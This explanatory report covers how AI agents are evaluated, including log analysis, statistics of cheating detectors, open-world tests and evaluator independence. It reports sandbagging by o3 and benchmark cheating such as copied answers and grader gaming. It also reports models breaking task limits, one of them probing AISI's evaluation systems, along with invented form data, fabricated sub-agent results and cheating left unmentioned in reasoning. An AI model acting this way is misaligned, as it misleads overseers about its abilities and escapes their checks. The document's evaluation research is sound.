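Internal validity is the match between a score and the ability it is supposed to measure. Scores are too high when agents copy answers or exploit grading faults, but they can also be too low. Transluce raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing software packages. METR found that a scoring bug had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on its HCAST benchmark by 16%. Occasionally a model underperforms on purpose. In a test by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly.

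External validity is the extent to which an ability carries over to real work. METR found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests, often because the code is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's standards. In 13 tasks from τ-bench, the simulated airline help desk, the customer presses the agent to break company policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar pass^5 scores. The sample is small and both models are old, but the difference would have mattered to an airline choosing between them.

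The remaining threat concerns safety, because a good score can hide harmful conduct. When other researchers had web agents work under a written policy, the agents violated it in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A failing score can also hide how serious the failure was. A coding agent scores zero whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes a whole branch of the project.

Most of these examples come from people who went looking for trouble. They establish that each problem exists, but not how common it is.

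One objection is that testers should build better benchmarks instead of reading logs. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut an agent might find over thousands of steps. Another objection is that a shortcut that works is a kind of ability. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. This reply is convincing for copied answers but less so for cyberattacks, since an agent that crashes a server by an unintended route has still crashed it.

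### Cheating on benchmarks

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

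A tool based on language models searched CAISI's old logs for cheating, and people checked every successful case it found. Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It affected at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack servers through known vulnerabilities. Several models found loopholes in a few of its tasks, so the higher rate probably reflects those tasks more than the models.

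CAISI reported that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none guessed right. Such attempts don't inflate a score, but they show what an agent will try.

These rates in one test are a poor guide to the rates in another. When five models attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks with internet access, CAISI found two successful solutions copied from newer versions of the code. Liu and Han found the same shortcut in 71% of their early attempts, which used other models and scaffolds. A new model's logs therefore need checking even if the rate in older logs was low.

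The logs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contained similar shortcuts. Narayanan and colleagues found eight cases in which web-browsing agents came across a task's answer online, although in some of them the agent didn't use it. On CORE-Bench, some agents guessed the values or typed in plausible ones instead of running the original code. The logs also revealed expensive mistakes, such as when Claude Opus 4.1, working for a simulated airline customer with a $1,000 budget, charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method.

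One of the most serious faults was in the official τ-bench software. It included a scaffold that showed agents some worked examples that were real tasks from the test. Log analysis exposed the leak after the team had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and the team threw the results away.

More recent models still cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits on what the agent may do. Every model AISI tested tried to go beyond those limits in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. In one run, where a faulty set-up had made the task impossible,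 the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

### A log analysis step by step

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure based on the practice of AISI, CAISI, METR, Princeton and others. In their worked example, the researchers investigate whether a model's unexpectedly poor result on hacking challenges was valid.

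The question guiding log analysis can start as broad as "can we trust this result?" After reading some low-scoring logs, the team noticed agents declining to take steps they described as too dangerous, so it asked whether refusals explained the failures.

The team collected 1,247 complete logs from four models, too many to read closely, so the guide suggests reading a sample. The sample can be random, or it can favour suspicious runs, such as those where an agent succeeded in very few steps or solved a hard task despite failing easy ones. Choosing suspicious runs helps find problems but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur.

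A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because models phrase them differently. The team instead defined four categories of agent behavior: trying in earnest, refusing at first but then making real progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and refusing throughout.

**A model can label the logs.** The labelling model read each log in full, because an agent that refuses early may comply later. In early trials it sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the team clarified the instructions. The guide also recommends asking for an explanation and a supporting passage with each label, since labelling models sometimes report things that aren't in the log. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that its detectors became much more reliable once they had the intended solution to compare with. CAISI began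 with detectors that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see the cases a detector had missed.

A person can check a model's labels by labelling some of the same logs, ideally without seeing the model's answers. Dubois and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy on 400 samples. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some agents gave up after declaring a challenge unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behaviour. They then tested the new definition on the same hand-labelled set. A fresh set would have been a stricter test, because a definition adjusted to one set of logs will tend to fit it. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, so accuracy would probably be lower for subtle cheating.

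Once the labels are trustworthy, the tester can correct the score by rerunning the affected tasks or adjusting the result. Even a good detector can complicate this correction.

### From flags to a corrected score

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the honest runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
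| Honest runs | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The detector classifies 957 of the 1,000 runs correctly, but only 54% of the 83 runs it flags involved cheating. Honest runs outnumber cheating ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Reporting all 83 flagged runs as cheating would overstate the number of cheating runs by two thirds.

Reading all 83 flagged logs would separate the real cases from the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the five cases the detector missed. A tester who also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged logs would have only a 44% chance of finding any of those five. This is why CAISI and AISI describe their counts as lower bounds.

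A tester who knows the detector's error rates can estimate the true total without reading every flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of cheating runs that the detector flags, here 0.90. Specificity is the share of honest runs that it does not flag, here 0.96. The formula gives an estimated cheating rate of (0.083 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.05, or 50 runs in 1,000.

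The error rates are themselves estimates. If the tester had hand-checked 100 honest runs and found four false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 9.8%. At 8.3%, the detector would flag 83 runs even if nobody had cheated, so this check couldn't establish that anyone had. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak detector, because it divides by a number close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in a commercial agent's conversations. If a detector like that flagged nothing, the tester would still know almost nothing about the true rate.

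The tester still has to correct the score for the confirmed cases. Suppose the agent passed 600 of the 1,000 runs, and all 45 confirmed cheats were among the passes. Its score falls from 60% to 55.5% if the tester counts the cheats as failures, but only to 58.1% if they are discarded. Neither figure is quite right, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The best remedy, where feasible, is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the score hardly needs correcting if most of the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway.

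### How accurate automated readers are

Real detectors can do much worse than the one in this example, and many testers measure only how often the flags are correct, which is easier than measuring how many cases the detector misses. Narayanan and colleagues hand-checked 116 flags on three benchmarks and found 87% to 100% correct, depending on the benchmark. They didn't measure how many cases the detector missed, because that would have meant reading many more long logs.

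Kirgis and colleagues measured both misses and false alarms when they used models to look for faulty τ-bench tasks. They checked the 50 airline tasks by hand and judged 25 to be flawed, for example because the expected answer broke the airline's own policy. GPT-5 found 92% of these but flagged 35 tasks, so about a third of its flags were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% and flagged 33. The hand labels are also open to dispute, since an Amazon team that had checked the same tasks disagreed on nine of them.

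Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by about half. The agents averaged only 1.6% on the flawed half, so those tasks provided almost no information about them. But the researchers looked for benchmark faults only in failed runs, so their corrections could only raise scores, and they couldn't find tasks that agents had passed because of a fault.

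Cheating is hard to tell apart from honest failure. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small simulated task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records and can inflate its own completion score. Replaying each run showed whether the agent had cheated. With one set of instructions, a small Llama model caught 13 of 14 cheating runs but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another set, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four cheating runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught nine and raised one false alarm. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14, also with one false alarm.

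Fixed rules only detect known tricks, so Kezendirane also tested one that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but didn't flag any of the 25 new examples as manipulation. The Llama model flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that never happened. The samples are small, and both models are weak by late 2026 standards, so a frontier model would probably do better. The experiment still shows why a tester should check a detector's explanations as well as its verdicts.

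A detector's accuracy also depends on the information it receives, as CAISI's experience with intended solutions suggests. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model that saw only the task, the log and the result identified cheating correctly in 36.4% of runs, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. A log shows what an agent attempted, but whether the attempt affected the score depends on the grading code and how the environment was set up.

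These results bear on a third objection to log analysis, that it replaces one unreliable machine judgement with another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible for refusals and other visible behaviour, but it holds for cheating only if the log's reader knows how the grader works and what an honest solution looks like.

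### The Terminal-Bench case

Logs can also help explain why one model scores lower than another. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, 6.5 points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, in the same scaffold. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates the drop. The post is also a tutorial for Docent, Transluce's own tool for analysing logs, so Transluce had a reason to choose a case with a clear answer.

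Transluce first ran the benchmark again, and this time the newer model trailed by 11.4 points. It then found more than 100 pairs of runs in which one model failed a task that the other passed. For each pair, a language model compared the two logs and wrote a short explanation of the failure. A summary of these explanations suggested that GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting files, while GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long jobs, such as training a model or installing large packages.

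To test this hypothesis, Transluce counted the timeouts. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. Neither model's instructions mentioned a time limit. On the tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points.

The timeout count is reliable because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The filtered comparison shows that the newer model's deficit came entirely from tasks on which at least one of the two models ran out of time. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 Codex is the better model, or that it would have finished those tasks with more time.

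The filter favours whichever model times out more. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks and fail on unrelated ones. One fails only by running out of time, and the other only by submitting a wrong answer. Dropping every task with a timeout leaves the 60 tasks the first model solved, of which the second solved about 36. The first model now leads by 100% to 60%, although the two are equally good. Some of GPT-5.1 Codex's 7-point lead could come from this effect.

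A rerun with a much longer limit would settle the question, and telling both models about the limit in another rerun would show whether they can budget their time. The longer limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0 have largely removed the problem for newer models. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own analysis, because fixing a failure found in a log might only reveal the next one. To find out, they would have had to save the state of each run at the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there, which they couldn't afford.

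### Logs too long to read

Logs get harder to analyze as runs get longer. Kezendirane cites a finding by Martin and Roger (2026) that frontier models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Splitting a log into pieces helps a model by giving it less to read at once, but it can separate an action from the instruction that made it a violation.

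*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents free software, released in October, that turns a long log into a timeline. The user first describes the kind of test and defines the activities to look for. Ordinary code then extracts facts that need no interpretation, such as the number of tokens used or the moment the agent delegated work to another agent. Language models label the rest. Each label links to the passage it came from, and the software stores the settings so that others can inspect how the analyst reached a conclusion.

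The authors tried the software on a single run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent wrote a research paper with the help of 79 sub-agents. The timeline showed a long initial setup of tools and permissions, and heavy spending on drafting and reviewing the manuscript. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The agent may have developed hardly any ideas of its own, but each output could have only one main label, so the software may have missed ideas that came up during other work.

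Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this measures repeatability, not correctness, because a model can make the same mistake five times. The agent under study was also Claude Opus 4.7, which makes shared blind spots more likely. Only expert labels could show how often the timeline is wrong, and this run had none. Until someone collects them, Transect is best used to decide which parts of a log a person should read.

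### What logs leave out, and who gets to see them

Even reading an agent's complete log may not reveal its reasons, because the agent may not write them down. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI didn't have access to the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

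Missing reasoning hampers the search for deliberate underperformance more than the search for cheating. A model has to act to cheat, and its tool calls remain in the log, but if it fails on purpose without writing down why, the log may look like an honest failure. Apollo Research could recognise what o3 was doing on the physics questions because o3 wrote it down.

Outsiders often can't see the logs. Logs can contain trade secrets and personal data. Publishing them also risks contamination, since they reveal the tasks and often the solutions, which later models may learn in training or find online during a test. But withholding logs makes evaluations harder to check. When users discovered that agents could find future bug fixes in SWE-bench's project histories, they could check how far this had affected the leaderboard because its logs were public. CAISI found out that other evaluators had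 been running the same benchmark without internet access only by reading their published logs.

CAISI suggests sharing logs for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private, or at least publishing the settings and the method of review. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs behind the scores they announce with new models, with sensitive details removed and access limited to independent evaluators where necessary. They ask the same of publishers of benchmarks and leaderboards, and propose a public register of each benchmark's known faults. Toolmakers should provide tested definitions and compatible log formats. Companies that use agents should specify which failures they can't tolerate, since they know their customers and legal duties best.

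The authors think log analysis remains uncommon because it takes time and money and nobody is held accountable for skipping it. Better tools would reduce both the time and the money. Accountability is harder, because if access to the logs is restricted, the developer would usually still decide which evaluators see them.

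## Testing agents on open-ended work

Reading logs can correct a benchmark's score, but it can't add the kinds of work the benchmark left out. A tester can write checks for the calendar bug because everyone agrees on what the repaired program should do, but nobody can write them for deciding which features a calendar needs or whether a research result is worth publishing. People have to judge the results of these open-ended tasks, and part of the job is working out what a good result would be.

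### Why automatic scores mislead in both directions

In their paper on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues argue that if a task is precise enough to score automatically, developers can also train on it. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks many times and strengthens whatever earned a high score. The training tasks closely resemble benchmark tasks, and Harbor, a leading platform, hosts both. A model can therefore improve greatly at such tasks but less at work that has no automatic score. Training for the score can even make a model less useful. A model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure.

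Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent capable of a job may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or has sent a website too many requests. A person could clear the obstacle in a minute, but nobody can do that across hundreds of tasks. Cost is another limit. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and a benchmark with 300 tasks of that size would cost $6 million. Most benchmarks also report average performance, but someone who wants early warning of a new ability needs to know the best an agent can do with generous resources.

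### Open-world evaluation and the App Store test

Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluation for a test on a long, messy real-world task, judged mainly by people who study what the agent did. They look for five features:

- The agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are few enough tasks to examine each one closely.
- People may step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test.
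- The verdict rests on the logs more than on a single score.

No single feature determines whether an evaluation counts as a test of open-ended work. Claude's long attempt to play Pokémon counts, although it took place in a closed environment. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser doesn't clearly count, because the main aim was to fix Firefox. Whether a set of tasks counts can also depend on how it is graded. Experts can grade the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval by hand, but most reported results come from a version that a language model grades.

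CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is Kapoor and colleagues' project for such tests. They recruited collaborators from government, universities and non-profits who disagree about the future of AI. For the first test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy around it, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review.

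The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had a virtual Mac, an email account and the necessary developer accounts. Setup took about eight hours of human work, and the team did two dry runs that stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

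The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it handed these checks to sub-agents and shortened its memory files without being prompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of where its login details were stored. Apple approved the app, but the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number when a form asked for one. The team had told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

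One success is enough to show that an agent can do this, but it is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the test also didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing because others could submit apps in bulk.

### Shadow evaluations

CRUX then turned to the harder question of whether agents can do AI research. In most earlier tests, agents had to improve a number, such as a small model's training speed. A few developers instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. But peer review is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers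 and report only the acceptances.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed a third method, the shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have learned the answer in training and can't find it online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

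The team worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS 2026. The papers were not yet public, and both came from people connected to the team. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute had co-written one, and Stephan Rabanser of the Princeton group had co-written the other with Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto. The papers' authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets that they thought would be sufficient.

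The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits can be combined, and a test of whether they affect behaviour it hadn't trained for. The second question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as medical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that, without access to the right answers, would go off when accuracy fell but not when changes in the data were harmless. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

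Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with extra-high reasoning effort. Each agent had $3,000 in API credits, further credits for renting GPUs (the chips used to train and run models), a virtual computer and open access to the web. It could delegate work to sub-agents and check its remaining time and money at any point. One sub-agent acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

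The agents originally had five days. Both finished with drafts that their own referee rated "Weak Reject", so the team gave them another day. It also fixed an OpenClaw bug and asked the agents to rewrite the papers because they were so hard to read. The authors still rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
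| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

In the personality study, the agent hand-picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", without giving a principled reason. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then counted such words as its main measure. Africa called this potentially circular.

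The other agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that didn't use the model's internals, which beat two established methods on artificial data. But on real data, the alarm's score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

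The reviewers did find the literature reviews impressive and the agents' early ideas similar to their own. One result was that a model can pick up the style of a misbehaving model without misbehaving, which Africa thought might be significant. The agents handled all the engineering apart from the OpenClaw bug, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat. Sub-agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

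### Five recurring failures

**Judging what counts as good research.** The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. They usually tried their most ambitious idea first, so dropping ideas early led them to weaker ones.

**Solving problems creatively.** The agents' own referee never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They mostly dealt with minor comments instead of redesigning a weak experiment or reframing the question.

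**Abandoning failed approaches.** The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and did not change approach again. Both agents could have started afresh with a sub-agent that had no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

Neither main run used half of its API budget. One agent declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and so underestimate how much more an agent can do in an hour than a person.

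**Following instructions.** The agents acknowledged the rules at the start and later ignored them. The agent studying personality traits had set aside about 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The referee rejected both papers, and both were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have had the same record. That record therefore doesn't show that AI can recognise good research. If it could, developers could use AI reviewers to train agents to produce better research. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark built on research directions that nobody has yet pursued, warns that a paper can look sound to an AI reviewer even when its experiments were never run as described.

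### Do two rejections show that agents can't do research?

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in the group's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports the results and calls them tentative despite its sweeping title. The App Store test needed only one success to show that something was possible, but a failure is harder to interpret because the next attempt might succeed.

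Two trials rule out little. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. Even an agent with a 70% chance on each paper would fail twice 9% of the time.

The reviews and logs are more informative than the two verdicts because they help explain why the papers failed. Neither paper was borderline, and the same weaknesses appeared in two earlier pilot runs with reasoning switched off. But all these runs concerned the same two questions, so they can't show whether agents would do better on more incremental research.

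The graders may also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa complained, in a comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own team's paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think the papers were too poor for it to matter. They are probably right about the verdicts, because the agents' referee had independently objected to the hand-picked traits and the leap from a few failed signals. Bias could have affected the individual scores more. To reduce the risk, graders could assess agent and human papers on the same question without knowing which was which.

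The comparison with human researchers is also incomplete. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing power than the agents. The team replies that it set only one question from each paper, and that the agents left resources unused and failed mainly through poor judgement. This is a good answer to the objection that the budgets were too small, but nobody tested how a skilled researcher would have done in six days.

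OpenClaw may have contributed to the failures. Its bug forced 14 restarts in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of what it had in memory each time. Eleven of the twelve collaborators had said beforehand that a better scaffold would, or might, fix a failure. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with the same time and API budgets. The agent again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new, although it found and used a real dataset. The published reviews by the papers' authors cover only the two Opus papers, so the team assessed this run itself.

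This agent had the opposite problem and spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. How agents manage budgets may therefore depend heavily on the model and scaffold, and better software could probably fix some of these problems. The agents showed poor research judgement in both set-ups, which makes that harder to attribute to OpenClaw.

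The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no worthwhile result, which may have led to the weak negative-results paper on alarms. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and it wants to include people who disagree with it on the core team for future tests. It published the reviews and survey answers, along with the logs for the question whose original paper is now public. It also reported disagreements among its co-authors, some of whom blame the agents' failures on faulty reasoning or fixation on an early idea rather than a lack of creativity.

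Newer models have since superseded both of those tested, which weakens the claim more than any of these objections does. The team also couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. In November, Kapoor and colleagues still cited only these first results and described the repeats as planned.

Some anecdotes point the other way. According to Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the academic Ethan Mollick got useful original research out of Fable 5.2. Neither account includes a count of failures, and Kirgis and colleagues see the same weakness in AI papers accepted by conferences. The intern comparison also implies supervision, whereas the agents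 in the shadow evaluations worked almost alone.

The trials are good evidence that two leading agents of mid-2026, working without human help, did poor research on two realistic questions whose answers they couldn't look up, but weak evidence about what agents could do by December.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its staff's everyday work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers tried to hand his own tasks to AI agents, and the agents failed all of them. The organisation expanded the idea in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt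 at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score models on each task against a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it met all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. The requirements they missed may have been the hardest, so they did not necessarily do 65% of the job.

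The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The agent in the alarm trial had similarly mistaken the limits of its own experiments for a fact about the world.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, fell short.

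These results support the shadow evaluations because they show similar weaknesses in much newer models, tested by a different organisation. Models have made some progress, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks as models master them is sensible, but a headline that no model met the standard will then tend to understate progress.

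The standard is also strict. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. Employees' first drafts often need revising too, so a single attempt without feedback tests whether AI can replace a worker outright, not how much time it could save a person who checks and corrects its work.

### Mathematical proofs and the dispute over checkable tasks

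GPT-6 Astra scored highly on three tests that a program can grade. The model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems with definite answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

AI has also gone beyond test questions. An OpenAI system proved the Yang–Mills result, a famous, previously open problem in the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI had not released it by 12 November. A second version is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed it.

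A computer could therefore check an answer to the Yang–Mills problem, even though nobody knew the answer beforehand. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean expresses the original problem, but after that the computer can reject a faulty argument however convincing it sounds. Neither question in the shadow evaluations could be checked this way. A program could test whether an alarm worked on a given dataset, but it couldn't decide whether the dataset was a fair choice or whether the alarm was worth a paper.

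This contrast supports the group's distinction between checkable and open-ended work, but it is evidence against describing the weakness as a general lack of creativity. Finding a long proof takes new ideas and a willingness to abandon dead ends, both of which the agents in the shadow evaluations seemed to lack. A plausible explanation is that AI systems can be inventive when they get reliable feedback on their mistakes, and do worse when they have to spot those mistakes themselves. The comparison can't prove this, because the mathematical work was done by a different system, which may have had far more resources. Subject matter could also explain part of the gap. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a mathematics record at its launch but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming, even though programs can score the results in both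 fields.

There is good evidence for a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues claim that the gap is widening, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because two trials from one summer can't establish a trend.

The gap matters for forecasts because the slowest part of a project limits its overall speed. Suppose agents do 80% of AI research a hundred times faster, while people do the other 20% at the old pace. The whole process would then be only about 4.8 times faster. If people were needed for just 2% of the work, it would be about 34 times faster. AI as Normal Technology uses this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that a few persistent bottlenecks could prevent explosive progress. The argument depends on how much of frontier AI development relies on open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

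## What makes an evaluator independent

Readers can't easily repeat an expert's judgement that an agent's research is weak or its conduct harmless, so they have to consider whether the developer could have influenced it. They don't have to do this for a computer-checked proof, which is equally valid whoever paid for it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, name conflicts of interest as a key problem when AI companies assess their own models. Hiring an outside organisation removes the most obvious conflict, but a developer can still affect the result in other ways.

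### How dependence can change a finding

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new agent keeps to a list of approved websites. In 12 of 200 runs, or 6%, the agent visits a site that isn't on the list.

If the developer owned the evaluator or controlled its board, it could cancel the project before anyone published that figure. Funding has a less direct influence, since an evaluator that hopes for another contract might report the 12 runs accurately but call them "rare". In *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's new laws on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Her remark is second-hand and doesn't include a case where an evaluator changed a finding, but it describes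 the early stages of evaluator capture, the loss of independence through reliance on the companies under evaluation.

An evaluator has more to lose if it does other business with the developer. If it also sells the developer training data or security software, it could lose that income too. And if it had helped to design the website restrictions, the 6% would reflect badly on its own work.

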